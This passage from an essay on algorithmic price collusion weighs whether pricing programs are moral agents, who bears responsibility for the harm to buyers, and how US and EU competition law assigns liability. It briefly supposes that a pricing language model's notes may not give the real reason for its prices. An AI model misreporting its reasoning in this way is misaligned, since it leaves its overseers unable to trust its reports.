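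The point about random draws settles little, because developers can turn the randomness off and the same questions about agency remain. Commitment is a more serious issue, since language models often fail to carry out the plans they write. A model that consistently carried out its plans for months would be harder to dismiss as an agent, though Keshet would still describe it as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A functionalist, who thinks that mental states are defined by what they do, would ask what human commitment involves beyond such behavior.

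### The comparison with companies

List approaches the question through companies, which many philosophers already regard as responsible for what they do. He proposes three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The entity must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them, it must have the information those judgements require, and it must control its choices. A well-organised company can meet these conditions through, for example, compliance departments and ethics committees. Unlike a dog or a hurricane, it is also what Philip Pettit calls "conversable", because people can challenge its actions with moral reasons and get reasons in reply.

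List thinks an electronic system could in principle meet the same conditions, though he thought existing systems fell short. He considers the objection that a company responds to moral reasons only because its members do. He replies that only the response of the company as a whole matters, however the company produces it, and that a machine could produce such a response by other means.

Courtenage (2023) argues in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that companies differ from machines because they have human members. A machine acts on beliefs and desires that its designers determined in advance. He compares it to a person who has been covertly manipulated, whom we would generally excuse. A company also gets its purpose from its founders, but it acts through people who can choose freely, so he thinks it can escape the influence of its design.

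List compares designers to parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The disagreement is largely about how tightly a designer fixes a machine's goals. Courtenage allows that a machine might be responsible if it has a "weak design", one abstract enough to leave it real freedom. A Q-learner hardly qualifies, because its developers leave its prices open but specify its reward exactly. A language model told to run a shop well comes closer, because although training has shaped its dispositions, perhaps nobody decided how it should weigh keeping a loyal customer against short-term profit.

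However, being manipulated excuses only someone who would otherwise be responsible, and a Q-learner wouldn't be responsible anyway. Courtenage also requires a responsible agent to understand what harm is and to know that its action will cause harm. A program whose table doesn't represent buyers can do neither.

### Acting on unfairness alone

List's first condition is a version of what philosophers call responsiveness to moral reasons, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. To meet it, a pricing program would have to recognise that a price is unfair and be able to change the price for that reason alone. A program that lowers an unfair price only because the price drives customers away or brings a fine does not meet the condition.

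Suppose a flood cuts off a town's water supply, and a Q-learner sets the price of bottled water. Its only input is the last round's prices, so it can't detect the flood. Its developers could add a flood signal, but if people will pay more for water during a flood, the program will learn to raise the price then. The developers could penalize it for charging high prices during floods, and a large enough penalty would teach it to charge less. It would learn just as readily to avoid high prices on Tuesdays if the penalty applied then. The developers would add the penalty because high prices during a flood are unfair, but the program responds only to the loss of reward.

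Children also learn fairness partly through reward and punishment, so this history can't by itself disqualify the program. But an older child can usually explain what was wrong with the high price of water, and she can see that the same applies to medicine in an epidemic, even if nobody has punished her for overcharging for it. The Q-learner's estimates change only after it has gone through the epidemic, with a new signal and a new deduction from its reward.

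Developers can also build in a moral limit directly. List describes this as one of two methods for making machines behave morally, the other being to train them on examples of good decisions. A price cap during floods would protect buyers immediately, and they might well prefer it to a program that made its own moral judgements. The cap would not make the program a moral agent, because the person who chose the cap made the judgement.

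A language model can recognise unfairness in at least one sense, since it can explain what is wrong with doubling the price of water after a flood. It can also change its prices when told to avoid collusion, as the agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* did. But a model that simply follows instructions would do this too, and would keep prices high if told to. Those agents also cut their prices further than fairness to buyers requires, perhaps because they interpreted the instruction as telling them to keep prices low in general, or because they left a safety margin. Without such an instruction, models in several experiments kept prices above the competitive level, although they could presumably have explained how collusion hurts buyers.

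A better test would leave out the instruction. An investigator could let the model choose between two prices that earn the firm the same profit, and mention in passing that the people who would pay the higher price can't buy anywhere else. If the model responds to unfairness, it should choose the lower price however the investigator words this fact, and it should not react the same way to an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the buyers' houses. The investigator could then make the lower price slightly less profitable, to see whether the model would still choose it.

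*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites several failures as evidence against robust moral competence in current language models. It reports that models can fail to detect violations of human values, and that the values they express can depend heavily on how a prompt is worded. Their answers may also be inconsistent across moral cases, and can draw on several incompatible moral outlooks instead of a stable one. The overview adds that people's favourable judgements of a model's moral answers are not evidence of moral understanding in the model.

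People are inconsistent too, and an employee may obey a rule against price-fixing without caring about buyers. But her colleagues can remind her of what she said last week, and she may refuse an order that conflicts with it. A pricing agent that keeps notes between rounds could conceivably do the same. Suppose it refused a manager's order to double the price of water, explained why, and kept refusing when the manager reworded the order and pointed to the lost profit. That would be good evidence that it met List's first condition. Courtenage would ask whether its developers had designed it to refuse, and Véliz would say that it still didn't care about anyone in the town. But a buyer could argue with it about the price and might sometimes persuade it to charge less.

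## Who is morally responsible for the harm?

Nobody can reason with Zhou's equation or a Q-learner, so anyone who objects to a price has to complain to the program's designer, the vendor who sold the program, the firm that uses it, or the human rival who went along with the high prices. Whether any of them deserves blame depends partly on who is complaining and about what.

### A smaller share and a higher price

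The rival can complain only about the split. In the later rounds of Zhou's experiment, the median student earned about 4 less per round than an even split would have paid, but about 25 more than competition would have. The rival has a stronger complaint if the program misled her, as the greedy trustee in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment misled its investors.

The buyers lose far more, because they get only a small fraction of what their money would have bought under competition. In *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, Michelson (2023) uses Joel Feinberg's term "noncomparative harm" for the effect of supracompetitive prices. People suffer a noncomparative harm when they fall below some baseline of well-being, and a comparative harm, such as discrimination, when they are treated worse than others. Buyers are therefore harmed even if they all pay the same price.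 The rival's smaller share looks like a comparative harm, and an even split would remove it without giving the buyers anything.

A harm is not always an injustice, though Michelson uses the two words as synonyms. A frost that ruins a harvest raises prices, and nobody has done wrong. Blaming someone for a high price assumes that they had a duty not to cause it. Most people think cartels have such a duty because they harm buyers, and buyers lose just as much when sellers reach the same price without meeting. Someone who thinks that firms may respond to each other however they like, as long as they make no agreement, will find much less to blame anyone for.

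### Control and knowledge

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, begin with H. L. A. Hart's story of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. The captain is to blame because the ship's safety was his job, his drinking helps explain the wreck, and he had the capacities and information that responsibility requires. If he drank because of extreme clinical anxiety, he might have caused the wreck without being to blame for it. Rubel and colleagues take responsibility to mean above all accountability, which means that others can fairly ask a person for their reasons.

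Ignorance does not always excuse a person who causes harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver who causes an accident by running a red light and did not know the rule. She is still responsible, because drivers ought to know it. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. A manager who never checks what her pricing software charges is in a similar position if checking is part of her job.

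Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines leave nobody with enough control or knowledge to be responsible. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it will do, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over control. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold fits neither pattern. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Because the lifts learn by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society must either give up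 such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which nobody can justly be held responsible.

A Q-learner that is still learning fits this description quite well, since its developers never specified what it should charge. But unlike the lift, which failed at its task, a program trained on profit has succeeded when it arrives at high prices. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions, arguing that knowing how well 97% of lifts perform does not rule out errors. However, high prices were the normal result in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, so a firm may be able to predict that buyers will end up paying more even if it cannot predict tomorrow's price.

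Simple rules can also surprise the people who wrote them. Michelson recounts that the price of a book on developmental biology climbed above $20 million on Amazon in 2011, apparently because competing programs kept setting their prices at fixed multiples of each other's. Anyone could have read and understood such rules, yet presumably none of the sellers expected the result. So whether sellers can inspect a program does not determine whether they can foresee what it will do.

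### Is there a gap?

Tigard denies that technology creates any such gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technological entities. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarises his view as the claim that there is no gap to bridge once we have clarified the concepts. This is plausible for some of the ways people hold someone responsible. For example, buyers can protest about a program's prices, and the owner can correct the program. But buyers may also want to know who deserves blame for last year's prices, which the flexibility of the practice does not by itself determine.

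*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies more directly to Matthias. Suppose a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, but she is still responsible because she chose to drive knowing the risk. Likewise, someone who deploys an autonomous system knowing what kinds of harm it can cause is responsible for that harm, even if they can't predict when or where it will happen. According to the chapter, there may still be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

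Foreseeing a kind of harm is not enough for blame. All drivers know that cars sometimes injure cyclists, but we don't blame a careful driver for a collision she could not have avoided. The risk must also be unreasonable, given what the activity achieves and how easily the person could have reduced the danger. Pricing software is often harder to justify by this standard than Matthias's other examples. One of these is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, where the patients who bear the risk of error also stand to benefit. When a firm's program reaches supracompetitive prices, buyers pay more and the firm keeps the profit. The firm could often have tested the program in a simulated market first.

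In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. He starts from Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did everything they should have. By this standard, the designer, the vendor and the firm might all owe buyers an explanation, even if they could avoid blame by showing that they took due care.

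A long list of answerable people may not help the buyers much. *Find the Gap* points out that the people inside autonomous systems rarely have roles that make them answerable to those the system may harm. For instance, an engineer at a software vendor may never hear from anyone who bought something at the price her program set. It can also be hard to divide responsibility among many people. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, but it was very difficult to say how responsible each one was.

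### Wanting someone to punish

Even if the buyers get their money back, they may have no culpable person to punish. Danaher discusses this problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. Victims can be paid by an insurance fund, or by a firm that is liable without being at fault, but neither gives them someone to blame. Danaher expects robots to cause more and more harm, and he argues that people who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment. Robots can't deserve it, and their makers often won't either, because he thinks retribution requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and not just ordinary carelessness. He calls this mismatch between people's desire to punish and the absence of anyone who deserves it a retribution gap.

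His evidence for the desire is psychological. People readily see agency behind events, and in experiments they punish those who break a group's norms even when this costs them money. Work by Carlsmith and Darley suggests that they also match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is. It is less clear that high prices provoke this desire. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* quotes an example from Robert Sparrow, well known in this debate, of an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Few people would react to an overpriced product in the same way. But Hilbe's students seem to have given up money to punish an unfair opponent when only cents were at stake, although many may have thought the opponent was a person.

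*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions whether we should trust the desire to punish. It treats retributive intuitions as deontological, meaning they judge acts by something other than their consequences, and applies an argument meant to discredit such intuitions. If that argument works, the desire to punish may still be a social problem, but leaving it unsatisfied would not be unjust.

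*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that a responsibility gap need not matter much, partly because engineers can stop a harm from recurring by repairing the system, without punishing anyone. But while the owner of a lift that strands people wants it repaired, a firm whose program has found a high price would lose money by correcting the program. The firm has little reason to do so unless someone can hold it to account.

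### "The algorithm set the price"

A firm may be clearly responsible for a price and avoid answering for it by pointing to its software. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering. They imagine the chair of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself, but she hands the decision to a committee of people who she knows will abolish it. When colleagues protest, she says that it was the committee's decision. By their definition, someone launders their agency if:

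1. they are morally responsible for some matter;
2. they ensure that another person, body or process has a causal role in it;
3. they attribute qualities such as neutrality or reliability to what that person, body or process does;
4. this obscures the extent of their own causal role; and
5. as a result, they fail to account properly for what they are responsible for.

Suppose a firm has installed the extortion rule to make its rival hold back supply. When buyers complain, the firm replies, "The algorithm set the price, based on market conditions." This is literally true, but the firm is responsible for its prices and chose to give the program a role in setting them. "Market conditions" suggests that the program neutrally reports a price the market has already determined, which hides the fact that the firm chose the rule to change those conditions. The buyers never hear the firm's actual reason,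 so all five conditions hold.

The same words can also be innocent. In a variation on the example, the chair expects any full committee to abolish the subject, but appoints one because she believes in democratic government. She has to account only for her decision to appoint it. Similarly, a firm that bought ordinary repricing software to save labour might say that the algorithm set the price. If the firm then explained the goal it had set for the program and how it had tested the program, its customers would have all the information they were entitled to.

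None of the five conditions requires an intention to mislead. In 2017, ProPublica reporters found that they could target Facebook ads at people in openly antisemitic categories, which the company's automated advertising system had generated from user profiles. A Facebook executive said that the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues have no doubt that this was true, but they still consider the case a clear example of agency laundering. A firm could therefore launder its agency over prices it never expected, for example by claiming that its program had created a responsibility gap.

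People also seem to behave worse when delegation offers them a way to deny their intentions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues asked participants to report die rolls, either directly or through a machine. Some of those who used a machine gave it explicit rules, some trained it by supervised learning, which means learning from examples, and some only set it a goal. The results of two studies were very similar:

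| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| **Directly** | 95% |
| **Through a machine given rules** | About 75% |
| **Through a machine trained on examples** | About 50% |
| **Through a machine given a goal** | Under 20% |

Köbis and colleagues predicted that people would cheat more in the groups that used examples or goals, because these make it easier to deny having meant to cheat. In one study, the odds of honesty in those two groups combined were roughly a twelfth of the odds in the other two groups, and in the other study they were roughly a twentieth.

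Writing an extortion rule resembles giving the machine rules, and telling a language model to maximise profit resembles giving it a goal. A vague instruction is therefore not proof of innocent intent. But misreporting a die roll is plainly dishonest, whereas every firm tells its staff to make money, so an instruction to maximise profit is by itself weak evidence of bad faith.

People also delegate to other people in this way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, who let people choose someone else to decide how much money to give away on their behalf. They tended to choose those who would give the least, and donations fell. In the paper's own experiment, however, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Delegation can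 apparently make conduct better or worse, depending on the situation.

### Three cases

In one case, a programmer sets *k* at 1.296 in Zhou's equation. In another, a firm trains a Q-learner on profit alone, and high prices emerge. In the last, a manager tells a language model to maximise profit and ignores its notes about avoiding price wars. If keeping prices high wrongs the buyers, a reasonable starting point for dividing the responsibility is:

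| | Extortion rule | Q-learner | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Designer** | Heavy, for choosing a rule that raises prices | Slight, for a general learning method | Slight, for a general-purpose model |
| **Vendor** | Heavy, if it knew what the rule does | Moderate, if it gave no warning | Moderate, if it wrote the instruction |
| **Deploying firm** | Heavy, if it knew what the rule does | Slight at first, heavy once it keeps the high prices | Heavy, because it had a warning |
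| **Human rival** | Some, for holding back supply | Slight if she follows, heavy if she leads | Slight if she follows, heavy if she leads |

The programmer who sets *k* controls what the equation does, and he can calculate in advance that a rival who settles on one quantity does best by supplying almost nothing. If he works for a vendor that advertises the program as a way to "stay competitive", and the firm believes this, most of the blame falls on him and the vendor. But the firm's belief excuses it only for a while. In Zhou's experiment, the median price rose to nearly twenty times its early level. A manager who saw prices rise like that in her own market while her costs stayed the same, and never asked why, would be to blame for her ignorance.

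The human rival also has considerable control over the price. If she supplies 3, the program supplies 3 in the next round, and the price returns to 20. She could end the harm to buyers by herself, at a cost of about 25 a round. The firm could also end it by always supplying 3, since her most profitable reply would then be to do the same. So the rival can have a fair complaint about her share and still be partly responsible for the price. She has a better excuse than the firm because she did not create the incentive and may not have understood it. Her excuse is stronger if her rent is so high that she would lose money under competition.

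The firm with the Q-learner could foresee less, though how much less depends on its rivals. Simulations have shown for years that such programs can reach high prices against each other, but the evidence is weaker when the rivals are people. In Werner's three-seller markets, prices were if anything lower with one program and two people than with people only. A firm that competes only with people could therefore reasonably have expected no increase. Once prices have risen, the firm no longer has that excuse, because it can cap the price or retrain the program with a different reward. If it keeps the program as it is because the profits are good, its responsibility is much the same as that of a firm whose manager chose the price.

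The vendor's responsibility depends on what it told the firm. Matthias allows that the manufacturer of a learning machine may be responsible for selling it without properly explaining its dangers. If a vendor knew that its program often learned to keep prices high, but promised the firm only "better margins", it would have little basis for blaming the learning process.

The rival may also cause the high prices. In the model of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, a seller who draws prices at random in the right way leads a learning program to raise its price nearly to the monopoly level. If a person did this on purpose, she would bear most of the blame, and the firm using the program might have only chosen a respectable algorithm. A person who merely noticed that the program's price had gone up and matched it would be much less to blame.

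Unlike the Q-learner's owner, the manager with the language model has a written warning in the model's notes. The notes may not give the real reason for the model's prices, but even an unreliable warning is worth investigating. If she read them and did nothing, she knowingly took the risk. If she never opened them, her responsibility depends partly on whether reading them was part of her job. Reducing the risk would have been easy, since in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* a plain instruction to avoid collusion brought prices below the competitive level.

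The manager could hardly have foreseen how much the wording of her instruction would matter. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, one profit-maximising instruction led to high prices far more often than another. Two managers could therefore take equal care, choose different wordings and have very different effects on buyers. It would be unfair to blame one more than the other for that difference alone. On Kiener's view, though, the manager whose buyers paid more would have a harm to answer for, and the other might not.

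Calling the program an agent changes these judgements less than one might expect. Suppose the firm had employed a human pricing manager, told her to maximise profit and ignored her memos about avoiding price wars. She would be a moral agent and could share the blame, but the firm would still have given the instruction, seen the warnings and kept the money. Her share of the blame would not reduce the firm's by the same amount, because blame is not a fixed quantity. The firm would have a better excuse if she had a long record of refusing to overcharge people and it had reasonably relied on her to refuse again. A Q-learner cannot give the firm that excuse because it cannot recognise an unfair price and refuse to charge it, though a future program that could do so might.

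If the program is an agent only in the strategic sense, the firm's excuse may even be weaker. A system that takes account of its rivals' reactions may find ways to raise profit that nobody at the firm had thought of. The firm is then less able to predict what the program will do from day to day, but has more reason to expect that prices will end up high. A vendor that advertises its software as an intelligent agent that outthinks the competition will therefore find it harder to claim that the high prices surprised it.

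## How does the law assign liability?

A firm can deserve blame for a high price without having broken any law. In the United States, prices above the competitive level are legal in themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts now read it as a ban on agreements between competitors. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) divides the making of a cartel into three steps: firms communicate, they adopt strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones, and prices rise. Only the first step is illegal, although economists call the second collusion and the third harms buyers.

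Judges have two reasons for stopping there, which Sethi calls the problems of proof and remedy in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*. If every petrol station in a town raises its price on the same day, the stations may be coordinating, or wholesale petrol may have become more expensive. Even when coordination is obvious, there is little a court can sensibly order. One lawsuit accused four petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard of fixing prices, which averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. The defendants asked whether they were supposed to stop posting their prices, and the appeals court accepted this objection.

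European law draws a similar line. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) explains that an agreement can be quite informal but requires a "concurrence of wills". A concerted practice is looser, but the firms must still have direct or indirect contact and knowingly cooperate instead of competing. Merely watching rivals and adapting to them is neither an agreement nor a concerted practice.

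### People who agree and software that obeys

In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty in the first criminal prosecution for price-fixing by algorithm. He had organised a scheme in which poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace used a pricing algorithm to collude. A year later, Britain's competition authority ruled against two poster sellers who had used software to avoid undercutting each other.

The sellers broke the law by agreeing to fix prices, so liability did not depend on any intent or understanding in the software. American courts can convict people of price fixing even if the plan fails. The same code could therefore be lawful for one seller to use but evidence of a crime for another, depending on what each had said to competitors.

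### A rival who gives in

Suppose a firm installs Zhou's extortion program against a human rival. She cuts her supply to 0.1 because smaller quantities have earned her more. Nobody has sent her a message, and she has promised nothing, whereas Harrington notes that successful American cases almost always include evidence of communication. In European terms, the firm has taken a unilateral measure. Although buyers now pay about 28 times the competitive price, the firm has probably broken neither American nor European competition law.

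The law on single firms doesn't fit the extortion program much better. Section 2 of the Sherman Act can punish a monopolist for shutting out competitors, but the program keeps its rival in business and makes her richer.

The answer might change if the firm told her about its rule. In *United States v Foley*, a Washington estate agent hosted a private dinner for his competitors and announced that he was raising his commission from 6% to 7%, whatever they did. Several followed, and Sethi treats the case as a standard example of a tacit agreement. European law can also treat one firm's conduct as an implicit invitation that another accepts. If a firm privately explained its equation to its rival and she then cut supply, the firm could be in the same position as the agent, and she could be in the same position as the competitors who followed him. A seller who accepts an invitation to keep prices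 high is a party to the agreement, whereas a shopkeeper who pays a gang is not its accomplice.

The closest real case is the Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit against Amazon over an algorithm called Project Nessie. According to the complaint, Nessie predicted whether other online stores would follow a price increase. Amazon raised its price if they seemed likely to follow, and the algorithm reversed the increase if they didn't. The Commission alleges that this earned Amazon over $1 billion between 2016 and 2018, and that Amazon switched Nessie off when regulators were paying closer attention.

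In 2024 a federal court let the claim proceed under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition", even though the other stores had not agreed to anything. According to Sethi, the court treated Nessie as unilateral conduct that is unlawful only if there was anticompetitive intent. The relevant intent is Amazon's, so the claim does not depend on whether Nessie had any. On this approach, a firm that installed Zhou's equation to make a rival hold back would have much more reason to worry about liability than a firm that trained a Q-learner on profit and was surprised by the result.

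### Could the programs themselves agree?

Harrington imagines two managers who each buy a learning program without knowing that the other has too. Neither manager can predict what the programs will do, and prices rise. The managers have no agreement with each other, but a company is also liable for what its employees do, so perhaps the programs, like employees, could have made an agreement on their companies' behalf.

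Harrington doubts that pricing programs can reach a "meeting of minds", the phrase American courts use. He cites the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but correctly answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding his answers. Even a program that understood its own prices would also have to understand that the other program was keeping its price high based on the same understanding. Harrington expects that no court would accept that programs have this shared understanding, and he concludes that collusion between them is currently lawful. A person competing against a program may understand the situation, but she has nobody to share that understanding with.

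### Banning the strategy

Harrington thinks the law should change. Courts focus on communication because they can't observe what a manager is thinking, but investigators can examine a program. He therefore proposes banning certain pricing algorithms, regardless of what anyone agreed or intended. To break the rule, an algorithm would need to have a punishment strategy, or something close to one; high prices alone would not be enough.

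In a toy market with one high and one low price, Harrington would let programs charge either price but not base it on the rival's past prices, so they could not punish a rival for cutting its price. He says this rule would be too crude for real markets, where a rival's past prices also help a firm estimate demand. To find a better rule, researchers would run learning programs in simulated markets and look for program features that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. They would then forbid those features and rerun the simulations to check that high prices became rarer and competition did not suffer. To enforce the rule, investigators would read a program's code or, if it was a neural network, feed it various market conditions and record its prices. Harrington suggests Section 5 as the legal basis because it does not require an agreement.

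Whether such a ban would cover the extortion program depends on the wording. The program sets its supply based only on what its rival did last, so the toy rule would cover it. But Harrington defines a collusive strategy as a reward-and-punishment scheme that leads to supracompetitive prices when *all* firms adopt it. Two copies of Zhou's program would not do this, because the program keeps prices high only against a rival who gives in to it. Each copy would respond to the other's quantity with a slightly larger one, so even if both started at 0.1, they would be back near 3 within a few dozen rounds, with the price close to 20.

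The ban would also have to specify which deviations a punishment must deter, since trained Q-learners deter some and not others.

### Auditing the results

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, see problems with both of Harrington's tests. Reading code is expensive, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. A program can also behave well in a test and badly in the market, as Volkswagen's cars did with their emissions. They propose checking data that the program records while it is in use.

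For each price the seller charged, the auditor estimates what a different price would have earned on the same occasions if the rivals' prices had stayed the same. The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's costs, so the seller passes if, for at least one plausible cost, no other price would have earned it much more. Hartline and colleagues call this standard "plausible non-collusion". A seller can always meet it, whatever its rivals do.

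In one example from Hartline and colleagues, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, while colluding sellers might charge 0.60 and 0.66. But the higher prices would be competitive if the costs were about 0.26 and 0.38, so an auditor who can't rule out those costs has to let the sellers pass. Hartline and colleagues accept this limitation because courts can't directly observe what sellers are thinking either. They suggest that if a platform's pricing tool requires sellers to enter their costs, a regulator could hold them to those figures.

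A seller fails this audit if it repeatedly passes up profit for no plausible reason. It can fail without intent or a punishment strategy, and the audit does not measure harm to buyers. If we apply the audit to the quantity game, the extortion program almost certainly fails. When its rival supplies 0.1, the program supplies about 0.11, which would maximize its immediate profit only if a unit cost about 260 to make, but a unit actually costs 10.

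The audit would be less useful in the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues model, where a seller who draws prices at random leads a learning program to charge nearly the monopoly price. The program would pass because it earns as much as it can in the market it faces. The other seller would fail because she could earn far more by always pricing just below the program. But a rule that covers only algorithms would not apply to her if she set her prices by hand, and buyers would keep paying high prices.

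### Calling it an agreement

Sethi argued in 2026 that the Sherman Act needs no amendment to cover collusive algorithms. Courts tolerate ordinary tacit collusion because they can neither prove it reliably nor forbid it without also forbidding normal business. Neither reason applies to a pricing algorithm, because experts can test it and a court can order the firm to switch it off. Courts already find a "tacit agreement" when firms coordinate through an avoidable step that doesn't benefit buyers. In the 1990s, for example, US airlines used a shared fare database to signal future price rises, until a settlement with the government stopped them. Sethi argues that choosing a collusive algorithm is also an avoidable step of this kind.

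Sethi would have experts test whether a pricing program punishes price cuts, by reading the code if the rule is hand-written and by running the program in a simulation if it learns. The firm could respond that its program also makes pricing more efficient, but this defence would fail if a less harmful program offered the same benefits. The firm would therefore be liable for using a reward-and-punishment rule whose harm outweighs its benefits, and Sethi explicitly rejects intent as a requirement.

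The test for hand-written rules is the weak point. Sethi treats as suspect any rule that makes a firm's price depend on a rival's, and gives "0.998 times the rival's price" as an unambiguous example. But a shop that always undercuts its competitor by 0.2% is doing what buyers want, and two shops with this rule would keep driving the price down. The test for learning programs has a different problem. Many Q-learners respond to a rival's price increase by cutting their own price, so a price cut in a simulation is not enough to show that a program is punishing a rival.

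Sethi counts Nessie, a single firm's program, among the algorithms that the Sherman Act should cover, so the theory might apply to the extortion program too. It would then be hard to avoid treating the human rival as a party to the agreement, though she never chose the algorithm.

Brambilla tries something similar with Article 101. She concedes that tacit collusion between learning programs is lawful on the usual reading. But she argues that programs which watch each other's prices are in indirect contact, and that a program which recognises high prices as the best way to its goal is "knowingly" cooperating. Of the four proposals, only hers requires something like a mental state in the program. She admits that this stretches the word "knowingly", and a Q-learner's table holds only estimates of profit, which are hardly enough to count as knowledge. Her idea of contact is also very broad, since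 it would include petrol stations that read each other's signs. She would infer intention from the firms' conduct, especially if they installed no safeguards against collusion.

### Whose knowledge counts?

When a case does depend on knowledge, a court can consider what the people behind the program knew. It did so in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the dispute over a program that sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, which ran the exchange, cancelled the trades, and B2C2, which ran the program, sued. Quoine argued in its defence that the buyers had made a mistake, which can undo a contract if the other side knew about it.

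The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal examined the programmer's knowledge and ruled for B2C2. The programmer had included the extreme price as a precaution for times when market data ran short, and had not planned to profit from anyone's error. The majority considered the whole period from when the program was written to when the trades took place, so anything the programmer learned in between would have counted. One judge dissented, and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of such prices.

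*Quoine* concerned contracts, and competition courts need not follow it. But its reasoning would suit Zhou's equation better than a Q-learner, because the equation's designer chose *k* deliberately, while nobody chose the Q-learner's prices. The trial judge had already said that the law would have to develop for programs that might be said to have a mind of their own. The dissenting judge's approach might be easier to apply to such programs, since a manager can notice an absurd price without knowing how the program arrived at it.

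Brambilla considers treating the program as an employee instead. Under EU competition law, a company can be liable for what an authorised employee does, even if its managers knew nothing about it or the employee disobeyed instructions. If the same applied to a program with authority to set prices, the company's liability would not depend on how autonomous the program was. One obstacle is that "employee" has so far meant a human being. Another is that an employee who fixes prices knows what she is doing, so the company is liable for an offence that is already complete, whereas a program may do the same thing without that knowledge.

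The software's developer could also be liable. In *AC-Treuhand*, the EU's highest court upheld the liability of a consultancy that had helped to run a cartel, although it did not sell the cartel's product. Such liability requires that the consultancy intended to contribute to the cartel's aims, and that it either knew of the members' conduct or could foresee it and accepted the risk. A developer who sold competitors a program designed to keep prices high might meet this test, but the developer of a general learning method probably would not. Brambilla also discusses product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was not at fault. However, a program that increases profit as intended is not obviously defective.

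### When competitors share the software

Most of the recent American cases involve competitors who get their prices from the same vendor. The vendor has a reason to discourage its customers from undercutting each other, because they will pay more for software that increases their joint profits. Liability depends on whether the customers have an agreement with each other or only separate contracts with the vendor.

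In *Gibson v Cendyn*, hotels used the same price-recommendation software, and the vendor boasted that its clients accepted 90% of the recommendations. Sethi reports that a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that competitors who subscribe to the same service engage only in lawful parallel conduct. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2026.

Tenants have had more success against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In 2023 a federal court in Tennessee allowed their lawsuit to go ahead, largely because they plausibly alleged that landlords who adopted the software began to put higher rents ahead of filling their flats. A landlord would have little reason to do this if it expected competitors to keep filling theirs. The Department of Justice brought its own case, alleging that RealPage's advisers pressed landlords who rejected recommendations. In November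 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents. The tenants' case was about what the landlords did after adopting the software, and the court did not need to decide whether the software had agreed to anything.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, goes further. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data. Using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy is illegal, and plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The law also bars users and distributors from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices, even without a conspiracy. It would still not help a seller who gave in to Zhou's program, because only one firm uses that program and it does not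 recommend prices to her.
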